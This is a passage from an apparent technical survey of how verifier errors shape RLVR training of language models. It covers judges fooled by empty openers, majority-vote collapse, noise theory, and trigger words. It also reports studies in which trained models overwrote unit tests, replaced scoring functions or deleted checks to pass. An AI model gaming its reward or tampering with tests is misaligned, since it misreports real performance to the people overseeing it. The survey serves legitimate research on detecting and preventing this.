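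A second run used the DeepSeek-trained Qwen model from LADDER as the policy and GPT-4o as the judge. The policy's exam score rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o scored only 42%. This is the paper's best evidence that a judge need not be able to solve the problems it marks. Training with LADDER's integrator had taken the same type of model from 50% to 73%, so training with the judge produced about three-quarters of that gain. The comparison is rough because the score was still rising when the researchers stopped the run to avoid paying for more GPT-4o calls.

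### A policy that only clears its throat

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run that went much worse, even though its judge had an easier task. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's response matched it. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems and instead produced phrases that usually introduce a solution, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, one such phrase eventually made up 94% of the outputs.

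If the judge accepts an empty opener nine times in ten, the opener earns more on average than a real attempt on any problem the policy solves less often than that. If the opener first appears in a group where the other seven attempts fail, and the judge accepts it, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would. Such groups are most common on hard problems. Once all eight attempts consist of the same opener and get the same mark, the reward no longer pushes the policy back towards solving problems.

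Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and several openers, to a range of judges. Each judge had the answer key. The table shows how often they marked these responses correct, on five sets of questions:

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
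| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The large Qwen judge seemed reliable on ordinary answers. Its agreement with human markers was 0.88, close to GPT-4o's 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Researchers usually validate a judge by measuring this agreement on a sample of normal answers, which would not have revealed the problem because normal answers are not blank.

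Asking a judge to reason first and then taking a vote over five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered the large Qwen model's average to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's to 40.4%. Hiding the question worked far better for mathematics. When the large Qwen judge saw only the response and the answer key, its rate on grade-school problems fell from 87.6% to zero. Simonds and colleagues could not use this method because their judge had no answer key and so needed the question.

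Zhao and colleagues also trained new judges on 20,000 extra examples, each of which was the first sentence of a solution, labelled "incorrect". The smaller judge accepted only 0.1% of the empty responses on average and matched GPT-4o in its agreement with people. But Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has trained a policy against this judge.

Whether a run collapses depends partly on chance. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a policy ten times under identical conditions against a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge that had the answer key. Five runs collapsed on MATH, a set of competition problems, and three on the grade-school set GSM8K. None collapsed after the researchers had trained the judge to reject known tricks. One stable run is therefore weak evidence that the next will be stable, which is a good reason to repeat the run with Simonds and colleagues' fourth Countdown prompt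 many times.

### Why a judge is harder to repair than an integrator

LADDER's integrator marks answers by calculation, so a designer can work out which expressions it would wrongly accept and stop a policy from submitting the question as its own answer. A judge's mark depends on how a large neural network responds to a piece of text, and nobody can list all the texts that would produce a wrong mark. Gupta and Joshi report that after Li and colleagues had hardened their judges, a new search still found strings that made the judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers.

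A numerical check and a model judge also differ in their ordinary mistakes. LADDER's check sometimes accepts $x^3/3$ as the integral of $x^2 + 1/(1+x^2)$, but a tighter tolerance prevents this. A model judge that overlooks the missing arctangent once will probably overlook it whenever the policy leaves it out. When the judge and the policy start as the same model, they are also likely to share misconceptions, so the judge is weakest on the mistakes the policy makes most. Adding more judges has limited benefit. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Kohli (2026) in which nine leading models made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

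Judges do read answers better than rule-based checkers. On a benchmark of marking decisions, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right 94% of the time and a popular rule-based mathematics checker 67%, mostly because the rules failed to recognise answers that people would call equivalent. Simonds and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by letting the judge run code. For an integral, the judge could have a program differentiate the answer and compare its values with those of the integrand. The policy could then no longer exploit the judge's mistakes in arithmetic, but it could still exploit mistakes in what the judge chooses to run or how it reads the result.

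### Reward by majority vote

A policy can also mark itself without a judge if its attempts vote on the answer. *Co-RL* (2026) writes this reward for $K$ attempts with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ as

$$\hat a = \arg\max_b \sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_j = b], \qquad r_k = \mathbf{1}[a_k = \hat a]$$

Here $\hat a$ is the most common answer, and each attempt earns 1 if it matches $\hat a$ and 0 otherwise. Zuo and colleagues (2025) introduced this method as test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL. LADDER uses the same name for a different procedure, in which the model practises on variants of a single question. Zuo and colleagues' method trains on the test questions themselves, without variants or a verifier.

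Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12. If four of eight attempts give 12 and the rest give four different wrong answers, the vote picks 12 and training reinforces the correct attempts. If four give 15, three give 12 and one gives 9, the vote picks 15. Each 15 then gets an advantage of +1 and each 12 gets −1, so the policy becomes more likely to give 15, and 15 becomes more likely to win the next vote. The method therefore amplifies whichever answer is already ahead. With nine attempts per vote and only two candidate answers, an answer that the policy gives 60% of the time wins 73% of votes, and one that it gives 70% of the time wins 90%.

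This is useful on questions where the correct answer is the model's most common answer. Gupta and Joshi report that Zuo and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME by training on the questions without their answers, but warn that the model may have seen the questions before. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) studied the same reward at about the same time, but as a more general way to train a model, not only on the questions of one test.

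Zuo and colleagues found that at the start of training, the winning answer was correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. This happens because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If two of eight attempts give 15 and the other six give six different wrong answers, the vote is wrong, but six attempts still correctly receive 0. However, a high share of correct rewards doesn't ensure that training reinforces correct answers. The two attempts that give 15 each get an advantage of +1.73, so every attempt reinforced in this group is wrong, even though 75% of the rewards are right.

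*Co-RL* shows majority-vote training collapsing when it continues for long enough. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 study by He and colleagues in which every self-generated reward they tried eventually collapsed on large training sets, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising. This can happen because the reward measures only agreement, so a policy that answered 0 to every question would receive full reward.

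Even before any collapse, a model can lose the ability to solve some problems without its average score falling. Lin and colleagues (2026), also in Gupta and Joshi's survey, found that models lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned 0.7%, while single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose. If a policy goes from 60% to 100% on one problem and from 30% to 0% on another, its average rises from 45% to 50%, but it has permanently lost the second problem. This is an extreme form of the sharpening Yue and colleagues described, and it does the most harm to a bottom-up curriculum, which needs those rarely solved problems.

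### Letting code weigh the votes

Liao and colleagues (2026) proposed a repair in *Tool verification for test-time reinforcement learning*. They use code execution to check the attempts and give more weight in the vote to those that pass. Here is how the arithmetic works with an illustrative weight of 3 for an attempt that the code confirms and 1 for any other:

| Group of eight attempts (right answer 12) | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Confirmed attempts only |
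|---|---|---|---|
| 12 three times (two confirmed), 15 four times (one confirmed), 9 once | 15 wins, 4 to 3 | 12 wins, 7 to 6 | 12 wins, 2 to 1 |
| 12 five times (none confirmed), 15 twice (one confirmed), 9 once | 12 wins, 5 to 2 | 12 wins, 5 to 4 | 15 wins, 1 to 0 |

In the first group, the checks overturn a wrong majority vote. In the second, the checks are wrong, but the other votes outweigh them unless the system discards those votes.

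This matters because only 25% to 39% of the attempts that the tool confirmed were correct, according to Gupta and Joshi. Weighted voting still beat plain majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, while discarding the unconfirmed attempts made results worse. A verifier too unreliable to supply the reward alone can still keep training from rewarding a wrong answer that most attempts share, as long as its errors differ from the policy's.

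*JURY-RL* (2026) does better still with a stricter check. It takes the majority answer and tries to prove in Lean that it is correct. One of its models averaged 35.40% over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% for training with the true answers. Human labels can also prevent collapse. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which getting human answers for 20% of the problems was enough if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random. None of these methods is fully self-marking, since each uses some information other than the policy's own answers.

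### Do judges improve faster than policies?

Simonds and colleagues leave open whether, as models become more capable, their ability to exploit judges will grow faster than judges' ability to catch them. They are cautiously optimistic because GPT-4o resisted manipulation under every prompt, while the small Qwen judge did not.

Zhao and colleagues' results make that look less secure. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step" as the answer to 53.6% of grade-school problems. The two findings can both be true, because Zhao and colleagues submitted the phrase themselves, whereas a policy has to find it by chance, and the GPT-4o training run ended early. Within the Qwen family, the models with 32 and 72 billion parameters were easier to fool than those with 7 and 14 billion, which marked well and accepted empty responses fairly rarely.

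Stronger policies are also harder to mark even when they aren't exploiting flaws in the marking, because their mistakes are more plausible. Gupta and Joshi cite Zhou and colleagues (2026), who tested a judge outside training, without an answer key. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote them got stronger. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A fixed judge may therefore work well on the easy problems early in a curriculum but fail on the hard ones near the end.

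Simonds and colleagues propose training the judge along with the policy. The closest evidence on this idea comes from Intuitor, a method that rewards a policy for being confident in its own tokens. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy exploited a frozen copy of the confidence scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer that changed with the policy lasted the full 150-step run. In longer runs by other groups, the changing scorer also collapsed.

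Replacing the judge with a better one can also make the problem harder to see. In *Examining reasoning LLMs-as-judges in non-verifiable LLM post-training* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi also cover, policies trained against judges that reason before marking learned to fool the stronger model meant to audit them. One reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark. A program would have exposed such a policy at once on Countdown or integrals, but there is no such program for creative writing.

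## How verifier errors change what the model learns

Zhang trained models on MBPP tests that let some wrong programs pass, and this did the models almost no harm. But a judge that accepted empty openers as correct answers ruined a training run. The damage depends on both the number of errors and whether they are random or follow a pattern that the policy can learn. Random errors are the simpler case, and the theory of them is fairly complete.

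### How much signal a noisy verifier leaves

Suppose a verifier accepts a share $a$ of wrong attempts and rejects a share $b$ of correct ones. A correct attempt then earns $1-b$ on average, and a wrong one earns $a$. The difference is

$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that this number, which statisticians call Youden's index, determines the direction of GRPO training. A perfect verifier has $J = 1$. At $J = 0$, the verifier accepts correct and wrong attempts equally often. Below 0, it accepts wrong attempts more often than correct ones.

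To see why, let $p$ be the share of the policy's attempts at a problem that are wrong. The average reward is

$$q = (1-p)(1-b) + pa = 1 - b - Jp$$

GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. In a large group, correct attempts therefore get an average advantage of $Jp/\sigma$, and wrong ones get $-J(1-p)/\sigma$. These differ by $J/\sigma$. Training makes correct attempts more probable if $J$ is positive and wrong ones more probable if $J$ is negative. If $J$ is 0, the policy only drifts.

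Rad and colleagues turn this gap into an equation for how the share of wrong attempts changes over training time $t$:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

- $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.
- $J$ sets the direction. Because of the minus sign, the share of wrong attempts falls when $J$ is positive.
- $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Random errors can make it much larger on problems that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves, and this slows learning there.
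- $p^2(1-p)^2$ is the product of two identical factors. One $p(1-p)$ appears because the update needs both correct and wrong attempts to compare. The other appears because a probability close to 0 or 1 hardly moves when the model's parameters change.

The equation describes a single problem with two kinds of answer, and it assumes very large groups and small updates. Its right side is zero at $p = 1$, so a problem that the policy never solves stays unsolved however good the verifier is.

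If $J$ is positive, the equation predicts that $p$ eventually falls to 0, and noise affects only how long that takes. Rad and colleagues estimate that training at $J = 0.5$ needs about twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. This estimate is right for a policy that succeeds half the time and a verifier with false positive and false negative rates of 25% each. At a success rate of 1%, however, the same error rates raise $\sigma$ from 0.10 to 0.44, and the equation predicts that learning is nearly nine times slower than with a perfect verifier.

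A KL penalty changes the end point as well. The share of wrong attempts settles where the effect of the reward balances the pull toward the reference model, and that share is higher when $J$ is smaller.

### Flipping the results of unit tests

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the result of the unit tests as the truth, then flipped it at random at chosen rates before using it as the reward. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. The untrained model solved 12.8% of 594 other problems at the first attempt. After training, the results were:

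| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Training with a verifier slightly worse than a coin toss removed almost all of the model's ability. Every setting with a positive $J$ improved the model, but none matched the accuracy of clean training in the time available. The experiment supports the prediction about whether the model improves or gets worse, but leaves open whether noisy training would eventually reach the same accuracy as clean training.

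At $J = 0.3$, the verifier that accepted 70% of wrong programs produced a gain of 1.8 percentage points, and the one that rejected 70% of correct programs produced a gain of 3.2. These gains should be equal if only $J$ matters. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to the last stage of learning, where, in their equation, the share of wrong attempts falls as $1/t^2$ without false negatives and as $1/t$ with them. But this implies the opposite result, because wrong attempts would fall faster with the verifier that accepted wrong programs, which did worse.

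The factor $\sigma$ gives a better explanation. For a policy that solves 13% of its problems, $\sigma$ is about 0.19 with only the false negatives and 0.44 with only the false positives, so learning starts more than twice as fast with the false negatives. Wrongly rejecting correct attempts adds little noise when there are few correct attempts to reject. According to the equation, the order reverses once the policy succeeds more than half the time, so false positives slow learning more at the hard end of a curriculum and false negatives more at the easy end.

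### The same verifier on easy and hard problems

A verifier that accepts 4% of wrong attempts and never rejects a correct one has $J = 0.96$. As with the judge that marked simple integrals, a larger share of its rewards goes to wrong attempts when the policy seldom succeeds. At a success rate of 1%, it rewards 1 correct attempt and about 4 wrong ones in every 100, so only about 20% of the rewarded attempts are correct.

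| Success rate | Share of rewarded attempts that are correct | Speed of learning relative to a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 96% |
| 10% | 74% | 84% |
| 1% | 20% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 15% |

The last column is calculated from the equation. Even at a success rate of 1%, where four in five rewards go to wrong attempts, learning still moves in the right direction at 44% of full speed. This result holds only if every wrong attempt has the same 4% chance of passing.

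In a large group at that success rate, an accepted attempt gets an advantage of about +4.4 and a rejected one about −0.23. The correct answer gets +4.4 every time. A particular mistake is accepted 4% of the time, so its advantage averages −0.04, and it slowly becomes less probable even though it is sometimes rewarded.

Now suppose that the accepted 4% all give the same wrong answer, and that this answer always passes. The error rate and $J$ are unchanged. But the wrong answer now gets +4.4 every time, as the correct answer does, and the policy produces it four times as often as the correct one.

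Rad and colleagues show that, in their model, when several correct answers all earn the reward, the one that was most common at the start gradually takes over. The same should hold for a wrong answer that always passes, because the update doesn't distinguish it from a correct one. At a success rate of 1%, the wrong answer starts with 4% of the attempts and the correct answer with 1%, so the wrong answer should take over. At a success rate of 50%, the wrong answer starts with only 2%, so the correct answer should take over instead.

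An easy-to-hard curriculum can therefore also protect against verifier errors. If practice on easier problems first raises the success rate on this problem from 1% to 10%, the model starts out giving the correct answer more often than the mistake the verifier accepts. This protection fails if the mistake is a trick that also earns rewards on the easy problems, because practice on those problems teaches the trick too.

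### How much random noise training tolerates

Plesner and colleagues flipped unit-test results while training Qwen3 8B on MBPP. When they reversed every mark in 20% of the groups, the average score on 90 other problems stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training, and at 30% it stayed within about 2 points. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, given so few problems and three to six runs per setting. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the score dropped substantially.

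Flipping every mark in a group is a mild kind of noise. It changes the sign of every advantage in that group, so if it happens to 20% of groups, the average update keeps $80\% - 20\% = 60\%$ of its strength and still points in the right direction. Flipping the marks of individual attempts lowered scores more. At a noise rate of 10%, Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.864 when they flipped attempts separately and 0.891 when they flipped whole groups, compared with 0.900 without noise. The 0.864 figure is based on only two runs.

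Groups in which every attempt fails account for at least part of such a difference. Reversing all eight marks turns eight failures into eight successes, which still produce no update because the marks are identical. Flipping each mark separately turns many of these groups into mixed ones, and training then reinforces a wrong attempt. Real verifiers seem to fall somewhere between the two cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which an answer checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight attempts, although differences in question difficulty may explain part of that correlation.

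Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the rewards on a share of mathematics questions. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, $J$ is only 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. At 50%, where $J$ is 0, it did not learn. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

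The effect of verifier errors also depends on the training settings. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, in El Mansouri and colleagues' runs, which had a fixed length and a KL penalty. Those runs also left out GRPO's cap on the size of an update, and a short test suggested that restoring it would recover about 6 points.

Some Qwen models can improve even when the rewards carry no information, so their results need particular care. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse.

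One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Another is that the cap on updates strengthens habits the model already had, such as reasoning in code. Researchers have not settled the matter. An experiment on noise tolerance is much more convincing if it includes a run with random rewards and a benchmark newer than the model.

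### Correcting the rewards

A designer who knows the error rates can correct for them on average. Xin-Qiang Cai and colleagues (2025) proposed two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards*. The first needs both rates and inverts the effect of the noise. For an observed mark $r$, the inversion is

$$\hat r = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, the reward for a pass becomes 1.14 and the reward for a fail becomes −0.29. A correct attempt passes 90% of the time, so its average reward is 1, while the average for a wrong attempt is 0. The method becomes unstable when $J$ is small. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$, the rewards are 5 for a pass and −5 for a fail, so a few unlucky marks can dominate an update.

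The second correction needs only the false negative rate. Gupta and Joshi explain that the training system can estimate this rate by sending about 10% of the rejected attempts to a small verifier model. When a checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, the correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With an ordinary rule-based checker, the two corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

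Both corrections must be applied after GRPO's normalisation, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel any fixed shift or rescaling of the rewards. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate, which fits the theory that random noise mainly slows training.

Such a correction cannot help against a wrong answer that always passes, because an accepted wrong attempt still earns exactly as much as an accepted correct one. In an experiment close to this case, which Gupta and Joshi cite, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong answers the model had given, so the verifier rewarded the model's own mistakes. Accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The second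 correction did not help, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates.

### One word that always passes

Egashira and colleagues compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on what an attempt contains. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can compute the exact answer, they could measure true accuracy throughout training while rewarding the policy through a faulty verifier. They trained two models with a close relative of GRPO for 500 steps, starting from single-attempt accuracies of 20.6% for Qwen3 1.7B and 16.2% for OLMo3 7B. The trained models reached:

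| Verifier's error | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
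| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by 3.4 points, while accepting every answer with the word "python" left it far less accurate than before training. The model began to write code-like text and make up the code's output, instead of just adding the word to its usual solutions. When the verifier accepted every answer with the word "Certainly", the model put the word at the start of mostly sound solutions, so accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. Once nearly every attempt earned the reward, there were no differences in reward within each group for the model to learn from.

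A second set of runs used three-word phrases to find out which triggers do the most harm. The harm depended on how often the policy already used the phrase and whether attempts containing it were better or worse than average. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" both appeared in attempts that were slightly worse than average. "Reason step by" was in 12.8% of the untrained model's attempts, and rewarding it led the policy to repeat the prompt over and over, with a final accuracy of 2%. "Let me verify" was in 5.9%, and the policy reached 89% accuracy without learning to use it. "To the result" appeared mostly in good attempts, and when it was rewarded, accuracy levelled off at 68%.

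A trigger also has to earn the reward reliably for the policy to exploit it. When "python" earned a false reward only half the time, a correct answer earned the reward twice as often as the trigger did. The policy stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

These results explain most of the disagreement about noise. Plesner and colleagues and Lv and colleagues flipped marks regardless of an attempt's content, so the policy could not increase its reward through irrelevant changes in behaviour. Zhang's leaky tests accepted particular wrong programs, but those programs shared little that would work on other problems. By contrast, the word "python" works on every problem, as did the empty openers that the language-model judge wrongly accepted.

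The theory of $J$ assumes that the false positive rate is fixed by the verifier, or at least changes slowly. But when the policy learns to exploit a verifier error, it changes that rate. An error that affects almost none of the untrained model's attempts can affect nearly all attempts later in the run, which moves $J$ towards 0. The verifier's error rate on a sample of the untrained model's answers does not predict this change.

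The model exploited near misses in the same way. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, and learning stopped. An instruction-tuned Qwen model, which could produce nearly correct answers from the start, did even worse. Its accuracy collapsed at every tolerance Egashira and colleagues tried except 0.01%, where it levelled off. This is another reason to tighten a tolerance like the one that let $x^3/3$ pass LADDER's check, although a policy can probably learn to give slightly wrong answers more easily in decimal arithmetic than in calculus.

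A verifier that accepts fewer wrong answers can also do more harm. Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range to cover near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the OLMo model ended up clearly worse. One likely reason is that one-sided errors teach the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate, while errors on both sides balance out.

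Systematic false negatives did much less damage, because the policy can learn to avoid whatever causes them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The OLMo model kept writing in English but repeated words until the language detector misclassified the text. False negatives that cover an entire subject are worse, because changing style cannot earn a reward there.

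### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

A verifier can have an exploitable flaw without anyone planting it. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to state a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the proposed rule to the same trains and checks the directions, so an answer that lists the eastbound trains instead of stating a rule also passes.

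To detect answers that only listed train names, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and ran each answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, while a list of the old names fails. At its lowest reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini produced no lists that passed the original check, but it produced 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. Across all the models, 40 such lists came from the ten easier difficulty levels and 458 from the ten harder ones. Gupta and Joshi report that one model used the shortcut on 74% of hard tasks.

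GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which Helff and colleagues classify as trained without RLVR, never used it. These models differ from GPT-5 in many other ways, so the comparison does not identify the cause. Helff and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of the same model, one with the original verifier and one with the verifier that renames the trains, and kept everything else the same. A gap between the reward and true performance opened partway through training and kept widening with the original verifier, but stayed near zero with renaming.

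The lists are concentrated on hard puzzles, as we would expect if accepted answers compete with each other. Listing the trains takes about the same effort at any level, but finding the rule gets harder, so the policy finds fewer correct rules to compete with the lists. The fix was simple because Helff and colleagues could state exactly what distinguishes a real rule from a list. They studied only one family of puzzles, and other tasks may not have such a clear test.

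### What the training record cannot show

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a condition for when accepted errors take up a growing share of the rewarded attempts. Their analysis assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct attempt. Let $h$ be the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. For accepted errors, correct attempts and rejected attempts, let $s_H$, $s_G$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which changing the model's parameters raises the logarithm of each group's probability fastest. The share $h$ grows when

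$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive when the changes that make correct attempts more likely relative to rejected ones also make accepted errors more likely relative to correct attempts. When it is negative, it protects the policy from accepted errors. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $h$ if the directions stay the same. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to how common they are, so those that are already common tend to become more common.

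In small simulations, the outcome depended on the share of accepted attempts that were wrong at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness improved for a while and then fell. At 50%, correctness fell throughout, while the reward kept rising.

Moya and colleagues then trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. The model first learned from examples, of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% failed the check. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

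This also shows how much $J$ can change during training. If the policy began close to the mixture of examples, the verifier initially accepted about 43% of its wrong answers, so $J$ was about 0.57 and learning should have gone well. By the end, the verifier accepted more than 99% of wrong answers, and $J$ was below 0.01.

Nothing in the training record would have revealed the problem. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a case in which every accepted attempt is correct with one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same marks in both cases, so the rewards, updates and saved answers are identical, and no program that relies only on this record can tell the cases apart. Someone who knows the task might still spot the fault at once by reading the answers, but they would be using information that the verifier did not supply.

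To remedy this, they independently check, or "audit", some of the accepted answers, then adjust the updates to make the errors they find less probable without slowing the rise in accepted answers. The model reached 97.2% correctness when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. These results are strong, but the task had one obvious trick and the audits never made mistakes.

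Occasional use of a perfect verifier helped less in the arithmetic experiment. Egashira and colleagues found that using it at every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays but did not stop the collapse caused by the trigger "python". Stopping the collapse required the perfect verifier at every second step. Even when accuracy recovered, the policy usually kept producing the trigger, because it had learned to combine it with correct answers, which satisfied both verifiers.

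### When the policy can alter its tests

A policy that works with files and commands may be able to change the verifier instead of finding a gap in it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the Countdown number game. The policy has access to both its solution file and the test file. A separate program checks the arithmetic, so the researchers can count every attempt that passes the tests with a wrong answer.

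According to Gupta and Joshi, two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to cheat, and their true performance stopped improving. In another experiment, six models first learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of them, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Their cheating peaked at 80% to 90% of attempts, and their true performance collapsed. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same worked examples, cheated little or not at all. Removing examples that had passed the tests with wrong answers prevented the models from learning to cheat from the examples.

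*Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes another experiment with the same game, in which 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. A model trained with ordinary RLVR soon exploited the tests. A model that was also rewarded for resembling the demonstrations cheated very little and came close to the accuracy of one trained on the true reward. This method works only if most of the demonstrations are free of cheating.

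Cheating can also return after it seems to have stopped. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied policies that could overwrite their evaluator. Gupta and Joshi describe a pattern in which early attempts at tampering fail, the policy goes back to ordinary solutions, and tampering later succeeds. In the worst case, Phi-4-mini tampered in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of a set of programming problems. Wu and Tang then reduced the advantage of attempts whose internal activations resembled those associated with shortcuts. Tampering fell to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose to 12.0%.

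Tampering was most likely to return when honest attempts rarely earned a reward. A reliable way to force a pass earns, on average, 100 times as much as an honest attempt on a problem the policy solves 1% of the time, but only twice as much on one it solves half the time. This is a reason to avoid training on problems far beyond the policy's ability, but the tests should still be kept where the policy cannot change them.

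Other researchers have seen similar tampering in programming and agent tasks. Helff and colleagues cite two 2025 reports, one by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one by Baker and colleagues. In these reports, models trained by reinforcement learning overwrote unit tests, replaced scoring functions, deleted checks or ended programs early to get a passing score.

The effects may also extend beyond the task on which a model learned to cheat. Wu and Tang cite *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) as evidence that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour in situations that have little to do with the training task. If so, a benchmark for the trained skill would miss part of the damage.

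## Which domains qualify

Integrals suit a bottom-up curriculum because one program can mark every new integral and a model can write thousands of easier ones. Few other subjects have both advantages. The cases so far suggest five questions to ask about a new domain before training on it:

1. Can the verifier mark a new problem as soon as someone writes it, or does each problem need its own answer key or tests?
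2. How often does the verifier make mistakes, and can the policy learn to produce the wrong answers it accepts?
3. How much computation does a check take?
4. Can a model or a program generate easier problems, and does solving them help with the hard ones?
5. Can the policy change the verifier, or find out what it will check?

| Domain | Marks new problems? | Errors | Cost of a check | Easier problems | Can the policy reach the verifier? |
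|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrals | Yes | A loose tolerance accepts near misses; the policy exploited copying until filters stopped it | Usually under a second | A model writes them; large gains | Only through its answer |
| Derivatives | Yes | Few, with an exact comparison | Usually under a second | Calculus rules supply them; some gains | Only through its answer |
| Generated puzzles | Yes, within each hand-written family | Few if the check is complete; models exploited one that was not | Usually under a second | A difficulty setting supplies them; gains if they exercise the right skill | Only if it can edit the test file |
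| Short programs | No, each needs tests | Tests accept some wrong programs; little exploitation on MBPP | About a second | Easy to write, but each needs trusted outputs | Yes, unless the sandbox prevents it |
| Software repositories | Only for bugs planted in working code | Tests reject good repairs and accept bad ones; some agents wrote code to fit the tests | Up to several minutes | Planted bugs, with little control over difficulty | Yes, unless the system restores the tests |
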